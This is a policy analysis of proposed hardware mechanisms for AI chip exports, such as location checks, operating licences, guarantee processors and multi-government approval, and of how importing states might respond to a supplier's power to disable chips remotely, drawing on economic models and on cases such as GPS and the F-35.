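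Feith's own advice to Congress supports the same conclusion. He wants to keep Chinese power inverters, transformers and AI servers out of American data centres, partly because someone could manipulate them remotely. In effect, he thinks the United States should pay to avoid equipment that a rival might control from abroad. He could fairly answer that China is an adversary, while most buyers of American chips are friends of the United States. Even so, his advice implies that a supplier's power to control equipment remotely changes what a government buys when it distrusts the supplier and has an alternative.

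### What this view predicts

If China was already committed to hedging, it should have started well before anyone in Congress proposed tracking or disabling chips in 2025. Its spending on domestic chips should not jump after such proposals or slow when Washington relaxes its rules. A clear acceleration in spending after the backdoor allegations of July 2025 would count against this view, unless it is explained by new factories or tools that happened to become available then.

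How much importers hedge should depend on the alternatives available to them. If two importers are equally worried but only one has a rival supplier or a chip industry, that one should hedge more, while the other should keep buying Nvidia chips regardless of what its ministers say. Huawei's foreign sales should grow as its output grows, even if American policy stays the same.

Importers outside China are also likely to accept more American oversight when it brings them more chips. They would probably choose tracked chips with a quick licence over untracked chips with a slow one. Until another supplier can deliver in quantity, importers that do hedge will probably do so mostly by stockpiling or smuggling American chips.

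Current sales can't settle the dispute with the industry, because both sides expect most importers to keep buying American chips for now. Importers' longer-term commitments are better evidence. If an ally with a secure supply of tracked chips started paying for slower alternatives soon after Washington adopted a shutdown power, the critics would have the better explanation.

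## The case that design decides, and the designs proposed

Many researchers who design controls for AI chips hold a third view, that importers' reactions depend on what a control can do and who operates it. On this view, an importing state mainly fears that one foreign government could cut it off at will. A control that does only one narrow thing, or that needs several governments' consent, should then cause less hedging. It could even leave importers better off if it led the supplier's government to drop a broad ban.

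### Narrow controls in place of broad bans

In January 2024, RAND proposed several hardware-enabled mechanisms, features of a chip or its firmware that let an outside party check or limit how the chip is used. The same month, the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2024), suggested using firmware updates to tie an early operating licence to the terms of an export licence for chips shipped to places where smuggling was likely. In December, a CNAS (2024) working paper argued that good mechanisms would allow "more surgical" restrictions, giving foreign buyers less reason to remove American parts from their supply chains. Its model of good design was Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module that protects the phone's owner.

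Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, proposed turning the idea into a trade rule. Under the American rules of January 2025, a company in a partly restricted country could import up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a licence, worth about $42.5 million. Burga would cut that limit to 200 in suspected smuggling hubs such as Malaysia and Singapore, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate. To earn the certificate, a chip would need location verification or a way to throttle its performance, plus some resistance to tampering. The United States dropped the January rules that May, so the numbers are out of date, but the same principle could work with any cap.

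As drafted, the proposal offers importers little. The 1,700 chips were already available to them, so with the certificate they would only avoid a cut. The chipmaker would also choose the mechanism, and the certificate would cover both location checks, which can't stop a chip, and operating licences, which can. A version closer to the third view would raise the cap above its current level and reward only mechanisms that nobody can use to shut chips down.

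O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, are more cautious about replacing existing controls with such mechanisms. They think governments would need extremely high confidence in a mechanism before lifting those controls, and that a mechanism is more likely to stop governments from extending controls to more countries. They also point out that chip companies could use these features to enforce their own terms of service, for example to keep gaming chips out of data centres. Buyers would then have to worry about the company as well as its government.

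Some support comes from Brazil, an importing state, where Gomes advises the government of the Federal District. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives demand towards smugglers and unmonitored providers, and it proposes hardware checks under an international body. This is one official's opinion, not Brazilian policy, and Gomes writes mainly about AI models that anyone can download.

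If the third view is right, an importer offered the same chip at the same price should accept a location check more readily than a licence that one government can withhold. It should also hedge less once it shares control. No government appears to have faced that choice. The closest evidence is Stewart Baker's guess that key escrow might have sold if Turkish courts had controlled Turkish customers' keys.

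### Location verification by signal delay

The Chip Security Act would allow ping-based checks, in which a trusted "landmark server" at a known address sends the chip a random message. The chip signs the message with a secret key and sends it back, which proves which chip answered.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. A circle of that radius around a server in Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur but not the Chinese mainland, which is over 2,000 km away. A cautious official might allow for a radio link, which carries signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, and widen the radius to 1,500 km.

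The owner can delay a reply, so a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains. The landmarks therefore have to be close to where the chips should be. Each reply also passes through the host computer, its network card and the internet, and *5G CATS* (2026) notes that their varying delays force the operator to set a looser time limit.

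In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that chipmakers write the firmware and run the servers, and that the Commerce Department ask exporters or owners to start a check. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* favors a third-party operator certified by the department, to avoid conflicts of interest. Either way, the importer would depend on an operator that Washington had chosen or approved. Some designs would give the operator less information. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe a chip that measures its distance from a landmark without identifying itself, then reports only that it is in a permitted area.

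If the chip loses contact, it keeps working. The lost contact looks suspicious, though, and officials would probably follow up with an inspection or, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, order the owner to send selected chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. The embassy check needs no special feature in the chip, so it might suit an importer that distrusts American firmware.

The cost estimates vary with the number of servers. In 2024 IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that setting up a system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million in total. Avellar and Grunewald, one of whom works at the same institute, estimate under $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Their range matches Transformer's report of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. Even the highest figure is about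 the price of 500 H100s.

Location checks work only after chips are installed and connected, so they miss theft during shipping. They also don't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks could therefore replace part of a ban aimed at smuggling, but not the November 2026 limits on renting chips to Chinese companies.

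### Operating licences and location locks

An operating licence is a short digital file, signed by whoever controls the chip. The chip checks the signature against a key built into it, counts down the time or calculations allowed, and needs a new file before they run out. The chip doesn't need a constant connection.

Designers prefer a licence that expires to a "stop" command because an owner could block the command. For this reason, Petrie and colleagues call a licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. But a chip that needs a new licence would stop whether the supplier refused to send one or the connection was lost. A supplier's bankruptcy or a war that cut the undersea cables could stop the chips even if nobody had decided to stop them, unless the owner could get a new licence some other way.

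*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes two licensing designs. Under RAND's "offline licensing", a GPU whose licence expired would drop to 1% of its normal performance. A later design would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each disabling a piece of essential logic unless it had a valid licence. Ten thousand of them would occupy less than 1% of an H100's area, though Ansari suspects that proper protection would need more space.

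A longer licence gives an importer more time to find other chips if renewal is refused: at most a month under a monthly licence, and up to a year under a yearly one. But it also lets smugglers use diverted chips for longer, so a supplier's government would want short licences.

A location lock combines a licence with a location check, so that the chip restricts itself unless a landmark server answers in time. This turns a monitoring tool into a means of shutdown, because whoever runs the server can disable a chip by not answering it. Petrie and colleagues suggest anonymous signals, which would stop the server from singling out one owner. They also suggest chips that accept landmark servers run by several states, so that no single government could disable a chip by switching off its own servers.

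### Limits on linking chips together

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Under RAND's "fixed set" proposal, a chip could exchange data at full speed only with an approved group of other chips. Another proposal, which grew out of a Commerce Department request for comment, would limit traffic outside the group to less than one gigabyte per second. A buyer could still run existing models but would struggle to combine several groups into one very large training cluster.

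The manufacturer would set the approved group before delivery, and the chips would then need no outside permission, so they would keep working if they lost contact. This makes a linking limit one of the least threatening designs for a buyer worried about a shutdown. The supplier would keep some power over repairs, since a replacement chip would have to join the approved group. In a study of 1,056 GPUs that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, a centre with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year.

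The buyer would also have paid for chips with a permanent ceiling, and a government that hopes to train its own leading models may dislike that ceiling more than a switch it never expects anyone to use. The limit may not hold for long. Ansari reports that startups had already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Chips with these limits did not exist when Ansari wrote in April 2026.

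### A separate processor that enforces agreed rules

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. An early description, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), required that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently breaking the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Three reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA developed the idea in April 2025.

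In this design, the manufacturer seals the AI chip in a protective enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data going in or out passes through the guarantee processor, which keeps signed records of the work. Guarantee processors in many machines can combine their records into one statement, such as that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train, without revealing anything else about it. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys and may also destroy the AI chip. That circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

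The risk to an importer depends on how the owner or a government configures the device. If it only keeps records, an inspector can ask for proof but can't stop the chip, which keeps running even if it loses contact. An owner could also bind itself to a rule for a fixed period and let others verify this. In the strictest version, the guarantee processor blocks forbidden work, such as a training run above a certain size, and the owner must install new rules every few months. A chip that can't get them locks down or falls back to a more limited set of rules.

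The main attraction of flexHEG for an importer worried about foreign discretion is that a rule normally applies to every chip alike, whereas a licensing authority can single out one owner. But rules only work for things a processor can detect. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching for security holes, which looks the same whether its user plans to repair them or exploit them. Somebody would still have to judge such cases, which would bring back some of that discretion.

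### Open designs, joint review and rival processors

Importers would also need reason to believe that a guarantee processor does only what its makers promise. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recommend open designs that any government can inspect, and cite existing open-source security projects such as OpenTitan. They also propose a joint review in which engineers from rival states justify each design choice to one another. Open publication alone may not be enough, since the National Security Agency has long been suspected of slipping subtle weaknesses into two published encryption standards.

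Even if a design is sound, the delivered chip may not match it. Aarne and Petrie propose putting observers from each major bloc in the factories and having independent testers examine perhaps one device in 1,000. If *p* is the share tested and *n* the number of secretly altered devices, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At that testing rate, the chance is 63% for 1,000 altered devices but about 10% for 100. Distributing the finished devices randomly would therefore matter too, because it would keep a saboteur from sending a small altered batch to a chosen country.

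If two blocs of states can't trust a common design, each could supply its own guarantee processor. Both processors would check the same work, and the device would run only if their outputs matched. Aarne and Petrie expect that countries outside both blocs could trust the device too, as long as the blocs didn't collude. They imagine the added cost rising from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. In a companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne 2025), they guess that data-centre owners would tolerate an added cost of 1 to 2% in ordinary conditions, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with high-level backing. Duplicate processors would therefore probably need strong political support.

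Duplicate processors protect against one bloc secretly letting its allies break the rules. They do much less against a deliberate shutdown, because a mismatch between the processors locks the device, and either bloc's processor could cause a mismatch. An importer that fears a cut-off might be worse off if two foreign suppliers can stop its chips instead of one.

### Approval by three of five governments

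Sharing the power to approve is a more direct answer to that fear. Suppose a national computing centre has 10,000 chips that need a new permission every three months, and that any government asked to sign has a 10% chance of refusing each time. These numbers are invented. With a single key holder, the centre has a 10% chance of losing its chips at each renewal. If any three of five governments can renew the permission, the chips stop only when at least three refuse. If they decide independently, the chance of that is

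10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or a little under 1%. If all five had to sign, it would be 41%, far worse than with one key holder.

The improvement depends on who holds the keys. If three of the five holders are close allies that always vote together, the risk goes back to 10%. A government that fears the United States would gain very little from a five-member panel that included the United States, Britain and Japan if it expected those three to agree.

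Sharing also risks deadlock. At Burga's price of about $25,000 a chip, the centre's chips cost $250 million, or about $170,000 a day over a four-year life. A 30-day stoppage would waste roughly $5 million, before counting staff or lost work. A deadlock over common rules would stop everybody's chips, whereas a single key holder can refuse one customer and leave the others alone. With a million chips under the same rules, the loss would be over $500 million a month. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state could use this threat to extract concessions, especially if it had found a way around the controls on its own chips.

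Their solution treats changing the rules differently from keeping the chips running. Every approving state would have to sign a rule change, which would expire after, for example, three months. A smaller number, perhaps a majority, could extend the existing rules if talks failed. If one signature were enough for an extension, an importer that held a key could never lose its chips because other governments refused to sign. But any approver could then secretly extend the old rules for some of its own data centres after agreeing to stricter ones, so greater protection for members would weaken governance.

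Most importers would probably not hold a key. Aarne and Petrie expect the approvers to be major states or blocs and suggest that smaller states could share one key. Major states would also resist simple majority voting, because the other approvers could pass a rule that slowed chips used mainly in one country.

A fallback set of rules would limit the damage from any refusal. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights because it would always allow certain work, such as running small clusters or approved models. A hospital could then keep using its diagnostic model during a dispute even if the national laboratory had to stop training a new one. Nobody could revoke the fallback rules or reliably correct a mistake in them. Aarne and Petrie think early versions of flexHEG would probably have to do without such rules.

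The table assumes that each mechanism works as its designers intend.

| Design | Cut-off it allows | Fear it removes | Fear it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional export controls | Refusal of supply for chips without a certificate | A ban on a whole region | The government can withdraw the certificate |
| Location verification | None directly, though a failed check may lead to refusal of supply | Refusal because of other buyers' smuggling | Foreign monitoring and false suspicion |
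| Location lock | Remote disablement by whoever runs the servers | Refusal because of smuggling | The servers may stop answering |
| Operating licence with one key holder | Remote disablement when the licence expires | Shutdown without warning, if the licence is long | One government's discretion, or lost contact |
| Limit on linking chips | None after delivery, apart from refusal of replacement chips | Shutdown of working chips | A permanent ceiling on training |
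| Guarantee processor that only keeps records | None directly | Exposure of secrets during inspections | Hidden flaws and later updates |
| Guarantee processor with expiring rules | Remote disablement of forbidden work, or of all work after expiry | Arbitrary treatment of one owner | Who writes the next rules |
| Approval by three of five | Remote disablement if three refuse | One government acting alone | Bloc voting and deadlock |
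| Irrevocable fallback rules | Remote disablement of work outside the fallback | Complete shutdown | Loss of large-scale training |

### Tampering, delay and later changes

Nobody has shown that these mechanisms can withstand a determined owner. The security features in today's AI chips mostly protect one cloud customer from another, and an owner who holds the chip has far more time and access than a customer. Ansari argues that the mechanisms need only make cheating cost companies more than compliance and, when a state cheats, leave evidence that inspectors can find, as nuclear safeguards do. That is a reasonable standard for an inspection agreement, but it may not persuade Washington to lift a ban. If it doesn't, importers would have to accept the mechanism without getting extra chips in return.

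Time is a bigger problem for the third view, because the most reassuring designs are the furthest from ready. Avellar and Grunewald think firmware-based location checks could be working within about a year. Ansari rates off-switches as plausible but still without working prototypes, and control by several parties as speculative, with no prototype and no settled answer to what happens when a signatory doesn't respond. A government in a hurry would probably get location checks first, then a licence with a single key holder, years before it could get a licence controlled by several parties.

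Petrie and Aarne estimate that building guarantee processors into all the leading chips would take one to four years, and that older chips would stay useful for leading AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. A programme that began in January 2027 would therefore finish replacing the older chips between late 2030 and late 2034. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the current wave of data-centre construction. Fitting a guarantee processor to existing machines, perhaps in place of the network card, would be faster, but an owner could disconnect it more easily.

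Until then, chips without the feature would remain in use, and a mandate announced years in advance would give buyers a reason to stock up on them. Aarne and Petrie propose registering these older chips so that nobody could gather them into a secret data centre. An importer might well see them as insurance against a cut-off and be reluctant to declare them.

Firmware updates could also add a shutdown power to a more limited mechanism. Petrie and Aarne think new firmware might be able to add an operating licence to some existing chips, so a buyer who accepts a location check has no technical guarantee that the next update won't contain a kill switch. Refusing the update wouldn't help if the chip stopped working without it. A treaty or contract might forbid such a change, but a chip that enforced the ban itself would need a precise definition of a "kill switch" and a layer of firmware that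 can't be changed. Petrie and colleagues consider such enforcement unlikely in early versions.

They conclude that the best way to keep a chip from reporting to its maker is probably to limit it to verification and the owner's own commitments, with no mandatory updates. An importer could trust such a chip more, but governments could not force its owner to fix a security flaw or accept a new rule.

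## What the power to disable adds to the fear of being refused supply

Importing states already worry about being refused supply, because the United States has blocked or delayed chip sales many times. Critics of shutdown powers and defenders of export controls disagree about whether remote disablement would make these states hedge much more. The answer depends partly on how much a buyer loses from a refused sale and from a remote shutdown, and on which hedges still protect it in each case.

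The American guidance of 31 May 2026, which closed the gap for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, is an example of refusing supply without disabling chips. It did not require data centres to stop using, storing or servicing chips they were already running, according to Quartz (2026). The supplier's government may want to do more than refuse supply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) observes that American leverage is "inherently limited" once chips are in China. Remote disablement would extend that leverage beyond the sale, which is why Ansari describes it as ongoing enforcement.

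### Chokepoints

Farrell and Newman (2019) give the standard account of this kind of power in *Weaponised interdependence*. They argue that global networks of money, data and goods tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Location verification would give Washington some panopticon power over AI chips, while refusing to supply chips and disabling them are both forms of chokepoint power.

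To cut other countries off from a network, a state needs authority over the network's hub as well as laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could cut banks off from SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. The United States could also spy on internet traffic, but it had no comparable way to make American internet companies exclude other countries. The Commerce Department can already refuse sales of AI chips, but to disable chips it would also need them to be built so that they can be disabled.

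This account gives some support to both sides of the dispute. Like the critics, Farrell and Newman expect states to insulate themselves even if they only fear being targeted. But they think states stay in a network until the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, so a fearful importer may keep buying for years. They worry most about American allies, who are the most likely to control important hubs or build credible alternatives.

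### How much a supplier can demand

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn the argument into an economic model. Their main example is financial services, but they intend it for any industry in which scale matters. Governments first set taxes and subsidies for their own companies. The dominant supplier's government then makes each foreign company a take-it-or-leave-it offer: meet a demand, or lose access to the supplier's products. The company accepts only if

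V − T ≥ V°

Here V is what the buyer earns with access, T is the cost of meeting the demand, and V° is what the buyer would earn without access. The demand can't cost the buyer more than losing the supplier would, so the most a supplier can extract is V − V°, which leaves the buyer with V°.

Suppose a computing centre earns 100 with American chips and would earn 60 if it were refused new ones, because its existing chips would still work. The supplier's government can then demand up to 40. If it could also disable the existing chips, cutting the centre's earnings to 20, it could demand up to 80. This example extends the model of Clayton and colleagues, which has no installed base because buyers use up their inputs as they go. It suggests that the power to disable chips remotely would increase a supplier's leverage even if nobody ever used it.

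A buyer can protect itself by raising V°, usually by supporting a home alternative. This is expensive because, in the model, each user of the global service makes it more productive for all the others, wherever they are, while a home alternative improves only with home use. The closest equivalent for AI chips is CUDA, the programming platform that Nvidia has refined for nearly two decades. Just Security agrees that CUDA's libraries and tools give developers a strong reason to keep using it, but doubts that selling chips to China would create lasting dependence.

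When one country leaves, the global service becomes less useful to the others, which gives them more reason to leave too. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". In their basic model, fragmentation is complete because each government expects the supplier to take the whole benefit of access and so bans the supplier's service. All of them end up worse off than if nobody had been able to coerce them. Clayton and colleagues regard that result as extreme, and their fuller model has only a tendency towards fragmentation.

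Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, finds a milder version of the same waste. In a two-country example, the importing country reaches its target for home production with or without coordination. The countries still trade every product under a shared system of import certificates, but at most half of the products when they choose tariffs and subsidies separately.

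For AI chips the loop is probably weaker at first, because while Nvidia can sell everything it makes, a customer that leaves frees up chips for the others. The remaining customers would be harmed later, as fewer developers wrote software for CUDA.

In the model, a supplier can also gain by limiting its own power. Suppose its government could credibly promise to take no more than 10 of the centre's 100. The centre would keep 90 and have much less reason to pay for an alternative, while the supplier would get 10 instead of losing the customer. Clayton and colleagues prove that, in their basic model, a small enough limit leaves both sides better off than no limit. However, the promise has to bind future governments.

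### The last few percent of a market

Power in the model rises steeply as one supplier approaches full control. If a supplier with share *s* of a country's foreign purchases withdraws, the effective price of those purchases rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(1/(σ − 1))

where σ measures how easily buyers can replace one foreign product with another. If σ is 2, a figure chosen for simplicity, losing a supplier with an 85% share makes the input almost 7 times as expensive. At a 95% share, it becomes 20 times as expensive. A country that moves only a tenth of its purchases elsewhere can therefore remove about two-thirds of the potential price rise.

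Fishman, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in April 2026, puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market above 85%. A buyer worried about Washington would have to add the shares of AMD and other American suppliers to that figure. This puts the buyer further up the steep part of the curve, where a small second source could, in principle, add a lot of safety.

The formula assumes that the second source can sell more at its current price, but Huawei has few chips to spare. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds switching costs, inventories and the time it takes to build new factories, which market share leaves out.

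### Matching the hedge to the threat

| Hedge | Refusal of supply | Withdrawal of service | Remote disablement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile of chips without a shutdown mechanism | Protects until the chips are out of date | Protects partly, without updates | Protects |
| Stockpile of chips with an operating licence | Protects while the supplier renews the licences | Protects partly | Gives little or no protection |
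| Second supplier under the same government | Protects only against one company's decision | Same | Same |
| Supplier under another government | Protects, if it can deliver | Protects | Protects against the first government but may add exposure to another |
| Home production | Protects, except where it needs foreign tools | Protects | Protects |
| Smuggling | Protects partly and unreliably | Gives little protection | Protects only if the chips have no shutdown mechanism |

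The usefulness of a chip stockpile depends on how the chips' licences measure use. A monthly licence would expire while a chip was still in storage. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence that instead unlocks a set amount of computation, which a stored chip could keep until needed. That would give the owner a limited reserve, but a large enough reserve would defeat the purpose of the licence.

The critics' case is strongest here. A buyer that fears only refusal can order extra American chips, which increases American sales. That hedge fails against a shutdown mechanism because the extra chips could be disabled too, so the buyer must find chips without the mechanism, turn to another supplier, build its own or accept the risk. Remote disablement could therefore change how buyers hedge more than how much they hedge.

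### A fleet replaced over four years

How much the power to disable adds to a buyer's fear depends on how long its chips last. Suppose a national computing service spends $100 million a year on chips and replaces a quarter of its fleet each year. The probabilities and prices below are invented.

If the supplier refuses to sell for one year, a quarter of the fleet wears out without replacement. Output falls steadily from 100% to 75%, so the service loses 12.5% of that year's output. If the supplier disables the whole fleet for a year, the service loses all of that year's output, which is eight times as much. A 1% yearly risk of disablement and an 8% yearly risk of refusal therefore each carry an expected loss of 1% of a year's output.

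A service facing both risks would expect to lose 2% of its output, or compute that cost $2 million. If another supplier offered equally good chips that nobody could withhold or disable, for 40% more, they would cost an extra $40 million a year. Paying that makes sense only if losing compute does about twenty times as much harm as the price of that compute, which would be true of few ordinary uses.

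The switch still greatly raises what the service should be willing to pay for safe chips. If losing compute causes harm worth twenty times the compute's price, the risk of refusal alone would justify paying 20% more. Adding the 1% risk of disablement doubles that premium to 40%.

How much worse disablement is than refusal also depends on the length of the cut-off. For cut-offs of up to four years, the loss from disablement is 8/*n* times the loss from refusal, where *n* is the number of years, so it is 96 times as large for one month, 4 times for two years and twice for four years. A shutdown switch therefore adds most to the fear of a short crisis, in which a refusal to sell would do little harm.

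These ratios assume that the service can catch up as soon as sales resume. If it never makes up the missing purchases, it eventually loses a full year's output, spread over five years, to a one-year refusal, although it keeps the $100 million it didn't spend. Growth also narrows the gap between refusal and disablement. A service that had planned to double its fleet during the year would lose 42% of its planned output to a refusal, so disablement would be only 2.4 times as bad.

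### When the two risks are connected

The same quarrel could easily lead a supplier both to refuse sales and to disable the existing fleet. If the chance of a refusal is 8% and the supplier also disables the fleet in one of every eight refusals, the expected loss is about 1.9% of output, almost the same as before. The larger problem is that everything fails at once, so spreading chips across several sites or cloud companies doesn't help.

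Something similar has already happened with AI models. In June 2026, American export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 out of service, and customers on different cloud platforms lost access at the same time. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) explains that the legal duty fell on the model's supplier, so changing platforms would not have helped.

A shutdown mechanism might also make refusal less likely. Burga proposed looser export limits for chips with built-in controls. A buyer could reasonably accept a 1% risk of a one-year disablement if that cut its yearly risk of refusal by more than eight percentage points. Aarne and Petrie expect many buyers in restricted countries to welcome a way to prove that they follow the rules. But they point out that a mechanism can enforce one country's export controls even if foreigners don't trust it, so a supplier's government could impose the mechanism and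 offer nothing in return.

### Protecting only the most important work

Suppose that losing a tenth of the service's work, such as hospital and payment systems, would do harm worth 100 times the price of that work, while losing the rest would do harm worth only twice its price. If the supplier refuses to sell more chips, the service can drop its least important work, so the harm is about $25 million. If the supplier disables the chips, the hospital and payment systems stop too, and the harm is $1.18 billion, about 47 times as much.

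Safe chips for the most important tenth of the work would cost an extra $4 million a year and prevent an expected $10 million of harm. For the remaining work, they would cost an extra $36 million and prevent less than $4 million. The sensible hedge is therefore small, provided the important work can run on different chips without much new software. American suppliers would lose 10% of the order, but the harm Washington could threaten would fall by about 85%. Clayton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own model, finding that countries can gain much security with little overall fragmentation.

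### The supplier's own losses

Clayton and colleagues assume that a supplier loses nothing by cutting off one company, because each company is tiny. That assumption fits poorly when the cut-off targets a whole country. In Kranz's model of coercion, what one side can extract depends on the shortages both would suffer, how reliable third countries are as suppliers, and how far each side depends on the other. The United States relies heavily on Asian factories for chips, memory and packaging, so it would hesitate more to disable chips in Taiwan or South Korea than in Brazil.

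Refusing to supply chips immediately costs the chipmaker a sale, whereas disabling them affects chips the buyer has already paid for. Disabling chips is therefore cheaper in the short run and perhaps more tempting. But it would also alarm every other owner of the same chips, so a government that expects to sell many more of them has a strong reason to hold back.

The 1% in these examples is a guess, because no government is known to have remotely disabled another country's AI chips, and importers will make different guesses. If the true risk is 0.1% a year, the power to disable would add less than 3% to the expected loss of a state that expects a 30% chance of refusal, as China reasonably might. It would add 80% to the expected loss of an ally that puts refusal at 1%, but the total would still be only about 0.2% of output. The ally would have little reason to replace all its chips, though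 it might well move its hospitals to other chips.

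## Products that a foreign supplier could disable after sale

The closest evidence on how buyers react to the threat of remote shutdown comes from other products that depended on a foreign supplier after delivery, including satellite navigation, fighter jets, satellite internet, buses and solar equipment. Some buyers left the supplier, while others kept the product and blocked the supplier's connection to it, which is much cheaper if the product can run without that connection.

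### GPS and its rivals

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is an American military satellite network with a free civilian signal. A receiver calculates its position from the time signals take to arrive from several satellites, so it needs accurate data on each satellite's orbit and clock. Leick explains in *Letter from the Editor* that, under a policy called Selective Availability, the United States deliberately altered the orbit data the satellites broadcast and made their clocks jitter. Radio waves travel about 30 metres in 100 nanoseconds, so a clock error of that size makes a satellite seem about 30 metres nearer or farther than it is. In the 1990s civilian positions could be off by 100 metres, according to *Progressive generations of satellites from GPS II/IIA to GPS III*, while American military receivers could remove the error.

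Civilian users found a way to remove much of the error. A receiver at a surveyed point can measure it and broadcast a correction to other receivers nearby. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, even though another part of the US government had introduced the error.

In February 1999 the European Commission proposed Galileo, a civilian satellite navigation system under European control. The Commission wanted European companies to share in a growing market. It also warned that Europe would have a security problem if outsiders controlled the signals its ships and aircraft relied on. On 1 May 2000, Clinton announced that the United States would stop degrading civilian GPS signals at midnight (*Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, 2000). Washington had commercial reasons too, as the White House expected the market for GPS applications to double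 from $8 billion to over $16 billion within three years (*Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)*, 2000).

EU transport ministers approved Galileo's development in March 2002, although the Pentagon objected to the system's planned signals. Two years later the EU and the United States agreed to keep their signals apart, so that in a war American forces could jam Galileo without losing their own military signal.

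The EU had expected private investors to pay much of Galileo's cost, but their consortium fell apart in 2007. That September, President Bush agreed to stop buying satellites that could degrade the civilian GPS signal, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007). This was meant to make the 2000 decision permanent, according to the official GPS website's page on *Selective Availability*. Two months later, EU governments agreed to fund Galileo entirely with €3.4 billion of public money up to 2013. Galileo began its first services in December 2016. EU budgets from 2007 to 2027 set aside about €19.5 billion for Galileo and a companion system that corrects GPS signals.

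The United States ended Selective Availability, its deliberate degradation of the civilian GPS signal, in 2000, after the EU had proposed Galileo but before it had spent much on it. Bad timing therefore can't fully explain why this concession didn't stop the project. Selective Availability was probably only the most visible sign of a wider dependence. The United States still ran the satellites and could still deny the civilian signal over a chosen region, and the first satellite without the degradation feature did not launch until December 2018. The EU also wanted its own space industry, which had little to do with American behavior.

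China approved its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, in 1994. The programme was already under way in 1996 when, according to Chinese military accounts, missiles went astray near Taiwan because they lost GPS. That loss could at most have made the programme more urgent. China launched the first BeiDou satellites in late 2000, and the system reached global coverage in 2020. It cost about $10 billion, according to press reports.

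India's system has a similar origin story, widely repeated but poorly documented, in which Washington refused GPS data to Indian forces during the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan. India approved a regional system in 2006 for about 14 billion rupees, then roughly $300 million, and launched seven satellites between 2013 and 2016. By mid-2025, after clock failures and a launch problem, only four of the eleven satellites it had launched were providing full navigation service.

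Britain helped pay for Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, but lost access to its encrypted government signal when it left the EU. It set aside £92 million to design a replacement, then dropped the plan in 2020, when estimates of the full system's cost were as high as £5 billion.

Few users stopped using GPS because of this. A modern phone combines signals from several systems, so the rival systems gave users a backup at almost no cost. Hedging costs AI importers more, because they have to buy a second make of chip separately and often need different software for it.

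### American control of the F-35

In March 2025 the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and rumours spread that the F-35 fighter had a "kill switch". Fortune (2025) reports that the Pentagon's F-35 office denied it. According to Defense Mirror's *Lockheed Martin Faces Billions in F-35 Cuts Under U.S. Policy Shift*, Lockheed Martin, which makes the jet, did not directly deny it but pointed to assurances from European operators. Belgium's defence chief had "no indication that this is possible", and the Swiss defence ministry also dismissed the claim. Airbus promoted its Eurofighter as a European alternative, as critics of shutdown powers would expect a rival to do.

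Nobody has produced evidence that the jet has a kill switch, but foreign air forces need American spare parts, software updates and data files that help it recognise enemy radars. Washington could therefore make a fleet much less useful over time by withholding them.

Buyers had already objected that the F-35's logistics system sent data back to the United States and gave foreign air forces no way to withhold what they considered secret. Two partner countries threatened to leave the programme but stayed (Insinna, 2019, *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here’s why they didn’t*). The programme office added a filter that lets operators control what data leaves their country.

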